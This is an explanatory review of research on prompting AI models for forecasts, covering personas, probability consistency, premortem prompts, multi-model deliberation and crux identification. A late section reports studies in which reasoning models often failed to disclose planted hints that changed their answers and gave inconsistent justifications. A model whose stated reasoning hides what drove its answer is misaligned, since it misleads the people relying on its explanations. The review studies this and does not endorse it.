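Forecasters give AI models personas to try to improve their forecasts, with mixed results. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o forecast euro area inflation, growth and unemployment using the personas of 2,368 people with economic expertise. The personas gave no measurable advantage over the same prompt without one.

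The personas' forecasts were also nearly identical. For inflation in the current year, their standard deviation was typically 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.16 among human professionals, although the two groups were about equally accurate. A prediction interval based on the spread between personas would almost certainly be far too narrow.

*How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025), by contrast, found that the choice of persona clearly affected the accuracy of labour-market forecasts. An earlier study, which Iadisernia and Camassa cite, found that removing detailed personas made US economic forecasts less accurate.

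### Rating all the options together

When only one of several options can be true, their probabilities should add up to 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had models rate each of four options separately. On average, the four ratings added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked, when the answer appeared to be the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when it appeared to be the user's. The total can also be below 100%. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), separate ratings of three labels added up to 114% for one model and 71% for Qwen3.8-27B.

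AI forecasts often contradict each other when requested separately, and asking for them together mostly solves this. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, used questions from ForecastBench to test three rules: the probabilities of exclusive outcomes must add up to 100%, a broader event can't be less likely than a narrower one, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When each question had its own conversation, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 in one out of 30.

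The study didn't measure accuracy, and consistent forecasts aren't necessarily more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give the example of a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. At least one of these must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Changing both to 45% helps if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it replaces a correct forecast of 40% with a wrong one.

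Yuan and colleagues tested this on 1,587 ForecastBench questions. GPT-5.1, with a search tool, made separate forecasts for each question and about six related ones. The researchers then tried several ways of removing the contradictions:

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 sees all the forecasts and the rules, and reconciles them | +4% | all removed |
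| A formula makes the smallest changes that satisfy the rules | −3% | all removed |
| Average of ten rollouts per question | −7% | about half removed |
| A small model, trained for the task, also reads the reasoning behind each forecast | −9% | more than four fifths removed |

The gain in accuracy doesn't seem to come from comparing related outcomes, since the Brier score still improved by 9% when the trained model read ten rollouts of the same question instead of the related questions. The reasoning mattered more, since the gain shrank to 3% without it. In these tests, the model reconciled forecasts already made separately, so the results don't show how accurate GPT-5.1 would have been if it had forecast all the outcomes together.

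### Choices for a forecasting prompt

Asking for several probabilities in one request and giving the AI an expert persona are the only two of these choices that have been tested directly on forecasts. When outcomes are mutually exclusive, it helps to ask for their probabilities together because they will then usually add up correctly, but users shouldn't expect them to be more accurate. An expert persona is a poor choice, since it can raise stated confidence without improving accuracy.

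The experiments on authorship and order support presenting the model's answer as the user's to reduce overconfidence, but they used questions with known answers. On forecasts, this could lower confidence too much. The five models on KalshiBench were overconfident by 4 to 16 points, so cutting their confidence by the 18 points that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found for written percentages would make all of them underconfident. Trying the method on resolved questions first would show whether it overcorrects.

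The evidence doesn't generally favour asking for confidence before the answer or after it. Asking afterwards has better support when the model can work out the answer, as in mathematics. For a yes/no forecast, the choice hardly arises because the probability is itself the answer.

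## Whether asking how a forecast could be wrong improves it

Nobody has yet shown that asking a language model how its forecast could be wrong makes the forecast more accurate. In the most direct test, prompts of this kind seemed to help a little, but so did asking the model to repeat the question before answering. The evidence is somewhat better for having several models read and criticise each other's reasoning, at least when the models differ or have read different news.

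Reasons a forecast could be wrong can change it only if the model considers them before settling on a number. If a model answers "65%" and then lists three risks, the forecast is still 65% unless the user asks for a revision. Reasoning models read the whole request before they answer, so they may weigh the risks before choosing a number, but nobody has measured how often they do. In most of the experiments below, the model either gives its reasons first or can revise its forecast.

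### Thirty-seven prompts against a plain request

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a control prompt that asked only for a probability. Four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) answered 100 yes/no questions from ForecastBench. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended, and the models had no search tool. The researchers preregistered their analysis plan.

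The premortem prompt tells the model to imagine two futures, each a year away, one where the event has definitely happened and one where it definitely hasn't. For the second, the prompt includes the question "What chain of events and factors prevented this outcome?" The model then gives its forecast.

This prompt is a loose version of the premortem that people use for plans. The model has no forecast yet, so "failure" means only that the event didn't happen. But if the model thinks an event is unlikely, a story in which it does happen would show how the forecast could be wrong. The prompt also fits the questions badly because they all resolved within about three weeks, not a year.

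The table shows the results for the prompts that ask for doubt or criticism, with three others for comparison. Negative numbers mean a better Brier score.

| What the prompt asks for before the forecast | Main analysis | Simple difference from control | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premortem | −0.008 | −0.013 | 15.4 points |
| Reasons for and against | −0.009 | −0.014 | 15.2 |
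| Scenarios in which the event does and doesn't happen | −0.007 | −0.012 | 14.7 |
| A prediction interval | −0.006 | −0.010 | 15.6 |
| Three sources of uncertainty | −0.005 | −0.010 | 14.2 |
| Self-critique | −0.004 | −0.009 | 16.5 |
| A simulated debate | −0.003 | −0.008 | 13.9 |
| Caution about overconfidence | 0.000 | −0.004 | 13.7 |
| A simulated dialogue between a believer and a doubter | +0.009 | +0.004 | 13.9 |
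| *For comparison:* step-by-step reasoning | −0.011 | −0.016 | 17.2 |
| *For comparison:* repeating the question | −0.006 | −0.011 | 13.8 |
| *For comparison:* five candidate answers, then a choice | +0.033 | +0.028 | 17.5 |

The control's forecasts were 13.4 points from 50% on average. In the main analysis, none of the 37 prompts improved the score significantly. Two prompts, one asking for five candidate answers and one asking for explicit Bayesian updating, made it significantly worse.

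### Why the two analyses differ

Schoenegger and colleagues describe both sets of numbers as differences from the control, but the main analysis almost certainly compares each prompt with the average of all 37. Its estimates add up to zero within rounding, and each is about 0.005 higher than the simple difference from the control. The average prompt beat the control by 0.005, which accounts for the shift. The main analysis also adjusts for question difficulty and model ability, but that affects the margin of error and shouldn't move all the estimates by the same amount.

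Comparing the premortem with the control shows what a user gains by adding a premortem to a bare question. But all 37 comparisons use the same control answers, so if the control happened to do badly on these questions, every prompt would look good. Comparing the premortem with the average prompt removes the effect of that luck.

Compared with the average prompt, the premortem improved the Brier score by 0.008, with a standard error of about 0.0055. The 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of about 0.019 to a worsening of about 0.003. The models' Brier scores averaged between 0.21 and 0.23, so the effect could be anywhere from about a 9% improvement to a 1% worsening.

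The premortem's gain of 0.013 over the control had a p-value of 0.019, which would normally count as significant. I would discount this result because the test treats the four models' answers to a question as independent, although one surprising outcome can make all four wrong. If the differences on each question had a correlation of 0.5 across models, the standard error would rise from 0.0054 to 0.0085, and the gain would be only 1.5 standard errors from zero.

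The other reason is that the study tested many prompts. Among 37 useless prompts, about two would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. Schoenegger and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values and sets a stricter limit for the smaller ones. The premortem's p-value was the eighth smallest and exceeded its limit of 0.05 × 8/37, or 0.011. In the simple test, only three prompts were still significantly better than the control after the correction. Two of them asked how often similar events happen, and the third asked for a general principle to guide the reasoning.

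### More decisive forecasts

People become less confident when they argue against their own answers, but the premortem made these models more confident, moving their forecasts further from 50%. Self-critique moved the forecasts further still, while the explicit warning against overconfidence hardly changed them. Any effect the premortem had on the score therefore didn't come from making the models more cautious.

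The published averages imply that bolder forecasts alone would not have helped either, since moving all the control's forecasts away from 50% in the same proportion would have worsened its Brier score by about 0.002. So if the premortem's gain is real, it came from better discrimination.

But the gain probably isn't specific to imagining failure. Step-by-step reasoning improved on the control by 0.016, slightly more than the premortem did, and repeating the question improved on it by 0.011. The control prompt called for an immediate number, and these models did not reason at length unless prompted to, so almost anything that made them write something first may have helped.

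The self-critique and step-by-step prompts allow a closer comparison. Both ask the model to explain its reasoning at each stage, but only the self-critique prompt then asks it to look for errors and omissions. Adding the critique made the score 0.007 worse, which is less than one standard error. There is no sign that looking for mistakes helped these models once they had reasoned through the question.

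The experiment also tested a prompt that asked for a prediction interval and then a single probability based on it. Its gain was slightly smaller than the premortem's and equally uncertain. Because all the questions had yes/no answers, the result provides little evidence about whether asking for an interval improves a numerical estimate.

### Combined prompts and cruxes

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined prompts that had looked promising and added others from earlier research and automatic prompt generators. They used the same 100 questions and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. The main analysis again seems to compare each prompt with the average, which this time beat the control by 0.008.

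The prompt that combined a premortem with scenario analysis scored 0.004 worse than the average prompt and 0.004 better than the control, and neither difference was significant. The best prompt combined the premortem, pros and cons, scenarios and two questions about base rates. It scored 0.017 better than the control (p = 0.01 before correction for multiple comparisons, 0.105 after). Even if that gain is real, it may come from the base-rate questions, since base rates did better than the premortem in the first study. Schoenegger and colleagues report largely identical effects for the reasoning models.

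One prompt in the second study asks for something very close to cruxes. Experienced human forecasters wrote it for an earlier paper on ForecastBench. The model has to:

1. state the odds that the event will happen;
2. think of two or three statements that would make the event more or less likely if they were true;
3. give new odds of the event for each statement, assuming it is true;
4. give its final odds, taking all this into account.

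This prompt scored worst in the study, 0.016 worse than the control and 0.023 worse than the average prompt. The second difference remained significant after the correction.

One possible reason is that the steps have the model work out what would follow if each statement were true, but not how likely each statement is. Suppose a bill has a 20% chance of passing, and a 60% chance if the party leader backs it. If the leader has only a 10% chance of backing it, the 60% should have almost no effect on the forecast, but a model that has just written "60%" may give it too much weight. Consistent with this, forecasts from this prompt averaged 50%, compared with 42 to 45% for the models across all prompts. Also asking for the probability of each statement might avoid the problem, but the study didn't try that.

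### Models that read each other's forecasts

A second model may notice what the first one overlooked. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested this on 202 yes/no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. Groups of three models made separate forecasts, then read each other's forecasts and reasoning, reviewed them critically and forecast again. The group's forecast was the median of the three. Some groups had one each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had three copies of one model. Group members received either the same background information or different pieces of it.

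| Group | Brier score before | Brier score after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models, same information | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.014 |
| Three different models, different information | 0.153 | 0.145 | 0.26 |
| Three copies of one model, same information | 0.171 | 0.177 | 0.12 |
| Three copies of one model, different information | 0.169 | 0.170 | 0.90 |

Only the first result is significant, and with four tests a p-value of 0.014 is not strong evidence. But the difference between the effects for different models and for copies is hard to attribute to chance. It was 0.016, almost three standard errors, when all the models had the same information. Copies of a model that read each other's reasoning find little in it that they wouldn't have produced themselves.

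The experiment can't show whether explaining how a forecast could be wrong improves it, because every model wrote such an explanation before its first forecast. The opening prompt requires a scenario leading to "no", a scenario leading to "yes", and what would have to be true for the forecast to move in either direction. The gain of 0.009 came from adding other models' views to this process.

It is also unclear whether the arguments or the numbers produced the gain. Suppose three models give forecasts of 40%, 50% and 90%, so that the median is 50% and the average is 60%. If each model then moves its forecast towards the average, the median rises towards 60%, even if the arguments have no effect.

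*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had three copies of GPT-5.4-mini forecast 375 Polymarket questions from a fixed set of up to 30 documents per question. All three read the most relevant half, and each also got its own share of the rest. They then exchanged forecasts and reasoning and forecast again. The study also tested exchanging the forecasts without the reasoning.

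| Set-up | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One model, simple prompt | 0.201 |
| Ordinary debate, everyone reads everything | 0.202 |
| Divided documents, no exchange | 0.206 |
| Divided documents, one exchange of numbers only | 0.211 |
| Divided documents, one exchange of numbers and reasoning | 0.178 |
| Divided documents, two exchanges of numbers and reasoning | 0.196 |

Exchanging numbers alone didn't help, so the reasoning seems to matter here. An agent's reasoning is the only way for the others to learn what was in its documents. Ordinary debate, in which all the models had read the same things, put more forecasts on the right side of 50% (74% against 67%) but didn't improve the Brier score. The remaining mistakes must therefore have been larger, as they would be if the debate had made the models more confident.

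The score of 0.178 is probably better than the method's typical score. When Li and colleagues ran the method three times, its average score was 0.189, against 0.208 without the exchange, and the runs had a standard deviation of 0.009. The apparent harm from a second exchange could easily be noise. The gain from a single exchange is better supported, since DeepSeek-V3.2 improved by a similar amount, from 0.184 to 0.163. Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model, improved only from 0.209 to 0.204.

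### Giving contrary arguments a fixed weight

When people list reasons against their answer, strong reasons don't lower their confidence more than weak ones do. In *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025) avoid this problem by calculating the forecast from the arguments. A model writes arguments for and against a claim and rates the strength of each from 0 to 1, and a formula combines the ratings. For example, if a claim starts at 0.5 and has one supporting argument rated 0.8 and one opposing argument rated 0.6, the forecast is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6.

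In a deeper version, the model also writes arguments for and against each argument. This usually made the results worse. On 2,923 claims based on questions from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, the six models' average accuracy without news fell from 73% to 66%. On 388 Metaculus questions, it fell from 72% to 70%. The drop on the Good Judgment questions was only about one percentage point when the starting point was the model's own estimate instead of 0.5.

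Gorur and colleagues suspect that the second layer contains irrelevant arguments, and the formula counts an irrelevant argument if the model rates it highly. The models were small and are now old, so a current model might write better arguments. The study also didn't test a version without arguments, so it can't show whether the first layer helped.

### Contrary evidence in search agents

Agents that search the news can look for evidence against their forecast instead of imagining it. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built an agent that updates a short record after every search, listing its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. Murphy compared it with the same agent without the record on 400 instances of ForecastBench questions, averaging five rollouts for each.

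The results use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. The record raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's index by 3.0 points, from 70.2 to 73.2, roughly equivalent to a fall in the Brier score from 0.089 to 0.072. Gemini 3 Flash gained 2.0 points. GPT-5.4 lost 0.4 points, which could be chance.

The contrary evidence is only one part of the record, so the gains can't be credited to it. Almost all of them came from questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where the agent saw the current market or crowd forecast. Without the record, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 on these questions, worse than the 81.5 it would have got by copying that forecast. With the record, it scored 84.2, and the standard deviation across its rollouts fell from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0. The record may simply have kept the agent close to a good starting forecast. Murphy doesn't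 know the cause, and suggests that the record may also have led to better searches.

A model that critiques forecasts can also check disputed points if it has a search tool. In *AIA Forecaster*, a supervising model reads ten forecasts of the same event, identifies where they disagree and searches for information to settle the disagreements. Its Brier score was 0.1125, compared with 0.1168 for a supervisor that combined the forecasts without searching. In preliminary tests, however, Murphy found that a similar supervisor did worse than a simple average of the forecasts.

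More specific checks may be useful too. When *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) removed a step called scope checking from a structured forecasting agent, the Brier score worsened from 0.0764 to 0.0817. A fixed check like this gives the model a particular error to look for, unlike an open request for reasons it could be wrong.

### Overconfidence after naming a risk

The newest models can still be far too optimistic after being asked what could go wrong. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, each model read the log of its own work and forecast its score on hidden test cases. The prompt asked for a median, an 80% interval and the main risk, and pointed out that the hidden cases differed from those used during development. Every model's average forecast was still too high, by 13 points for Beam 1.0 and by 40 for Gemini 4 Argon. No model made a forecast without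 being asked about risk, so the question may have reduced the optimism without removing it.

Some researchers think extra reasoning can strengthen a mistaken belief. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Calibration error on these questions was higher at high effort than at low effort, by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. But higher confidence always raises calibration error on questions a model gets wrong and lowers it on questions the model gets right, so this result alone doesn't show that longer reasoning harms calibration overall.

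### The missing comparison

None of these tests on newer models isolates the effect of asking for reasons a forecast could be wrong. Some add other models' opinions, new evidence or a whole record of the search, and others make the request in every condition, so they have no comparison without it. Schoenegger and colleagues came closest with the prompts they tested, but they used models from 2024 without access to news.

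Access to news seems to improve forecasts more than the wording of the prompt does. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested eight models on 287 questions, and access to a news archive raised every model's Brier Index, by 3.4 points on average. The premortem prompt beat the average prompt by about 0.9 points on the same scale, though on different questions and with weaker models.

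A direct test would be fairly simple. A search agent makes a forecast, and researchers then give the same model the forecast and the evidence in two new conversations. In one, they ask it to reconsider and give a final probability. In the other, they ask it to give reasons the forecast could be wrong and then a final probability. The difference between the two final scores shows how much giving reasons adds beyond a second look.

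If scores vary as much from question to question as they did for the premortem, a test would need about 700 questions for a gain of 0.008 to be two standard errors from zero. That is feasible, since Yuan and colleagues used more than twice as many.

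## Whether the failure points a model names are the ones that matter

A model's account of how its forecast could fail can help a reader even if writing it doesn't change the forecast, as long as the weak points in it are real. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested the points that models name in advance, with discouraging results. These points differ from the ones on which the models' own forecasts disagree, and when events settle them, prediction markets move only slightly more than at a random moment. Models do better when they draw the points from reasoning they have already finished.

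### Where a model's own forecasts disagree

If a model forecasts the same event many times, its rollouts often rest on different assumptions. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, define a crux as a sub-question on which the rollouts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They asked whether a model can name these sub-questions in advance, using two sets of forecasts:

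- 59 games in March Madness, the American college basketball tournament. Each team had three scouting reports, written from different angles. GPT-5.4 nano forecast each game nine times, once for every pairing of a report on one team with a report on the other.
- 15 Metaculus events, such as whether the parent company of Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy before May 2026. GPT-5 nano forecast each event about 30 times and searched the web afresh each time.

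The comparison has four steps:

1. Before seeing any rollout, a model lists the questions on which it expects the forecasts to disagree.
2. A model reads the finished rollouts two at a time and writes down the factual yes/no questions on which they take different sides. Nine rollouts make 36 pairs.
3. The researchers draw 25 cruxes from each list and mix them. A matching model scores how likely each pair is to ask the same thing, and a clustering program groups the cruxes by these scores. Two cruxes belong together if settling one would settle the other.
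4. The overlap is the share of clusters that contain cruxes from both lists.

The overlap could be low just because most cruxes are alone in their clusters and so can't be shared. To account for this, Reber and colleagues keep the clusters fixed, shuffle the labels "named in advance" and "found in the rollouts" among the 50 cruxes, and compute the overlap again. After shuffling, a cluster of two contains both labels 51% of the time, and a cluster of three contains both 77% of the time. The baseline is the average over many shuffles, which is the overlap expected if both lists were drawn at random from a single pool.

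| | Overlap | Shuffled baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 59 basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| 15 Metaculus events | 39.9% | 70.9% |

The overlap was below the baseline in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events. Three open-weight models gave results in the same direction on the basketball games. Missing information can't explain the basketball result, because the model had read all six scouting reports for each game before naming its cruxes.

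### What falling below the baseline means

Reber and colleagues write that the models do worse than a random shuffle, which doesn't mean they do worse than guessing. The shuffle is a demanding standard because a list meets it only if its cruxes mix freely with the ones found in the rollouts. A list can therefore fall short just because it is written in a different style.

Style explains some of the gap. Of the cruxes found in the basketball rollouts, 91% included a figure, as in whether Iowa State forced 23 turnovers against Arizona State on March 7. Only 32% of the cruxes named in advance did. One without a figure was whether free throws would become a decisive factor. Prompting for more specific cruxes shrank the gap from 24.7 to 16.4 points, but only because the baseline fell; the overlap stayed at about 17%.

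The automatic matching may also have introduced errors. In a check on 2,000 pairs of cruxes from an earlier run, the clustering grouped together only 68% of the pairs that another language model classified as equivalent. That model's classifications still support the main result, however. It classified 31 of 982 pairs from the same list as equivalent, about ten times the rate for pairs from different lists (3 of 1,018).

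It is less clear that the disagreements between rollouts are the weak points a reader should worry about. Each basketball rollout read only one of the three reports on each team, so two rollouts may differ over Iowa State's turnovers because only one of them read a report that mentioned them, and anyone can look that figure up. Nobody can know before the game whether free throws will decide it, so a reader might reasonably find a warning about free throws more useful. The experiment shows that models can't foresee where their own reasoning will vary, but the risks they name could still matter. Reber and colleagues also point out that their overlap measure counts every crux equally, however little it would change the forecast.

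The researchers acknowledge other limits too. The forecasts came from small models, and a single model decided every match. On the Metaculus events, the much more capable GPT-5.4 named the cruxes in advance, but it saw only the question, not the search results. For example, several rollouts on Frontier cited the bankruptcy restructuring of its rival Spirit Airlines, which GPT-5.4 could have known about only from its training data. When the researchers drew a second set of advance cruxes for these events, the gap changed by about ten points, so the gap's direction is much more certain than its size.

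### Reading a finished rollout

Most users ask why a forecast could be wrong when they request the forecast or afterward, when the model can see its reasoning. Reber and colleagues tested something close to this. A model read one finished rollout, chosen at random, and listed the premises that would change the forecast if they were false. To keep the comparison fair, they removed that rollout's cruxes from the comparison list and rescored the advance cruxes against the shortened list.

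| | Games: overlap | Games: baseline | Metaculus: overlap | Metaculus: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named in advance | 14.6% | 41.4% | 35.1% | 56.9% |
| Taken from one finished rollout | 18.8% | 25.1% | 48.5% | 44.0% |

On the Metaculus events, the list from one rollout looked like a random draw from all the disagreements. On the basketball games, it came much closer to the baseline than the advance list did. About 12 cruxes from one rollout covered 29% of the disagreements, while 25 named in advance covered 26%.

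Some of this improvement may again be stylistic, because the prompt for reading one rollout was almost the same as the prompt for comparing two. The results still favour having the model finish its forecast first and then list the premises in its reasoning that would change the answer if they were wrong.

On the basketball games, a list from one rollout still misses most of the disagreements. Comparing five rollouts revealed 61% of the distinct cruxes found by comparing all nine. Comparing all 36 pairs of the nine rollouts cost an estimated 6 to 8 cents per game, not counting the rollouts themselves. A model other than the forecaster can make the comparisons. In a further test, models were at most about one percentage point better at predicting the cruxes of their own forecasts than the cruxes of another model's forecasts.

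### Errors that every rollout shares

Comparing rollouts can't reveal a mistake that appears in all of them. Suppose every rollout on Frontier assumes that the airline's lenders will extend its credit. The rollouts don't differ on this point, so it isn't a crux by Reber and colleagues' definition, even if the forecast fails because the lenders refuse.

Disagreement between rollouts can be a very small part of the total error. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use a standard identity for this:

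squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the individual forecasts − average squared distance of the individual forecasts from their average

If three rollouts give probabilities of 70%, 72% and 74% to an event that doesn't happen, their squared errors average 0.5187. The variance between the forecasts accounts for only 0.0003 of that, so their average still has a squared error of 0.5184. That remaining error is due to bad luck or a shared mistake, and we can't tell which by comparing the rollouts.

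Language models often repeat the same error. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, had models answer each trivia or science question 15 extra times and looked for wrong answers that came back every time. On the science questions, larger models made fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller ones did, but about as many that never varied. Checking whether the repeated answers agreed detected the varying errors well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.82 to 0.92, but was no better than guessing for the constant errors (0.36 to 0.54). Asking the model whether its answer was true worked somewhat better on the constant errors (0.53 to 0.75), so it can be worth asking even when all the answers agree.

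A different model may catch such an error if it doesn't make the same one. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5 14B kept repeating a wrong answer. But when several models get a question wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer. In the multiple-choice test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

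Forecasts are harder to assess, because a good forecast can still have a large error. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and concluded that asking all three is only marginally more informative than asking one. This correlation overstates how alike the models are, because Spiro subtracts the outcome from each forecast, so an unpredictable outcome pushes all three errors in the same direction. If two people forecast coin tosses by picking random numbers between 40% and 60%, their errors will have a correlation of 0.99 even though their guesses are unrelated.

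Aitchison and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the forecasts themselves. On 113 Metaculus questions, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4's differed more. Grok ranked only third in accuracy, but leaving it out of the best combination of five forecasts lowered the score by about 1.7 points per question, compared with less than 0.1 for leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini. These differences are small and come from a small sample, but they suggest that someone who wants a second model to look for weak points should choose one whose forecasts often differ from the first model's.

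### Cruxes that move a prediction market

Another way to test a crux is to see whether informed people change their minds once its answer is known. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, use prediction-market prices for this and score cruxes by their value of information, the amount of uncertainty that learning the answer removes on average. They measure the uncertainty of a probability p by its entropy, in bits:

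H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The value of information is then:

value of information = H(probability before the answer) − expected H(probability after the answer)

Suppose an event has a 40% chance, and the answer to a crux is equally likely to raise this to 60% or lower it to 20%. The entropy is 0.971 bits before the answer. Afterward it will be either 0.971 bits (at 60%) or 0.722 bits (at 20%), an average of 0.846. The crux is worth the difference, about 0.125 bits.

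In practice only one of the two answers ever happens, so nobody can observe both changes. Dai and colleagues score the change that did happen from p to p′ with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

score = p′ × log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) × log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

In the example, the rise to 60% scores 0.117 bits and the fall to 20% scores 0.132, which again averages 0.125. Subtracting the new entropy from the old one would give the rise a score of zero, because 60% is as uncertain as 40%. A single crux's score depends on which answer came true, so only averages over many cruxes are very informative.

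The benchmark contains 293 questions from Polymarket, each with one period of up to 30 days. For each question, eight models read up to ten news articles from before the period, and each model proposed one crux that should resolve during it. Another model searched the news to find when and how each crux resolved. The researchers compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before that moment with its average price in the 24 hours after.

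| | Average score (bits) | Average price change |
|---|---|---|
| Best moment in hindsight | 0.129 | 13.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 2.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | 2.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 2.3 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 1.9 points |
| Random moment | 0.007 | 1.9 points |

Of the eight models tested, only Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 did significantly better than choosing a moment at random, and that result is not corrected for multiple comparisons. No model could reach the hindsight score, because many of the largest price moves come from surprises or noise.

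The scores probably understate how much the cruxes matter. About 64% of them resolved "no" because nothing had happened by the deadline. Traders know the deadline in advance, so the price adjusts gradually. If a forecast depends on whether a company refinances its debt by June 30, the price may drift down as June passes without a refinancing, and a crux about the refinancing will score close to zero on the day it resolves.

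Dai and colleagues also report a comparison that doesn't depend on timing. Claude's cruxes resolved "yes" for 44% of the questions that resolved "yes" and for 32% of those that resolved "no". For all eight models together, the figures were 32% and 30%, so there was no detectable relationship. This comparison is also biased against the models, since it counts against a crux whose "yes" makes the event less likely, but it gives no reason to think that the weaker models' cruxes were good.

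### The Louvre jewels

One question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by December 31. Claude's crux was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect by mid-November, while DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. On October 25 the authorities announced two arrests, and the market's probability rose from about 24% to 43%. Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek's scored 0.002 because the charges came four days after the announcement, when the market had already adjusted.

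Small differences like this were common. Among pairs of cruxes with very similar wording that both set a numerical threshold, 84% set different ones.

An account of how a forecast could fail doesn't need this much precision. A reader told that "the forecast depends on whether the police find the thieves" would have known which news to follow, whichever crux the model was describing. By that standard, DeepSeek had named a real weak point, and CruxBench is too strict a test. Precise wording matters more to someone who wants to set an alert or decide in advance when to ask for a new forecast.

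### What the answers to cruxes are worth

Dai and colleagues also tested whether knowing how a crux resolved helps a forecaster. Three smaller models forecast each question from the same news articles, with and without one crux and its answer. With Claude's cruxes, the average Brier score fell from 0.198 to 0.176 and the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.690 to 0.730, so discrimination improved too. GPT-5.4's cruxes improved the Brier score only modestly and didn't improve discrimination. Many of its high-scoring cruxes concerned announcements and statements of intent, which can move a market even when they provide little evidence about the outcome.

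The forecasters in this test learned something that no real forecaster would have known at the time. The test also didn't compare this information with other later news about the same question, so part of the gain may come from having any later news at all. The result therefore supports using cruxes as a list of things to watch, but not expecting the list alone to improve a forecast. The crux prompt in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, which gave the models no answers, made forecasts worse.

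### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A model's account of how it could be wrong is also misleading if it leaves out what the forecast depends on. Suppose a search agent forecasts 70% mainly because it found a market price of 70%. The main weak point is then that the market could be wrong. If the account mentions only the news articles the agent read, the reader will check those instead of the market price.

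Researchers have planted hints to test whether models disclose what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints, such as a suggested answer, to multiple-choice questions. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found acknowledgment rates between 40% and 90%.

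Young also searched for keywords that acknowledge a hint and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. The search is crude, but the difference is large, and a model's explanation of how it could be wrong is normally part of the final answer. So a reader who can see the reasoning should check it for influences that the explanation doesn't mention, especially market prices and other people's forecasts.

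Planted hints are an artificial test, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found misleading reasoning on ordinary questions too. Some models gave the same answer to two questions that required opposite answers, and justified it differently each time. Reasoning models did this less often, but they still did it.

Explanations can still carry useful information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), 18 models made predictions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained them. Five other models then guessed what each model would predict for a slightly different patient. They made 11% to 37% fewer wrong guesses when they saw the explanation, depending on which model had written it. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five models guessed wrong after reading them.

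Most of this benefit didn't require special self-knowledge. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations removed 35.9% of the wrong guesses, and explanations from other companies' models that had given the same answer removed 31.7%. In every family tested, the models' own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Like Reber and colleagues' result on cruxes, this suggests that a model explains its own answer mostly as a well-informed outsider would.

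### Asking what would change the forecast

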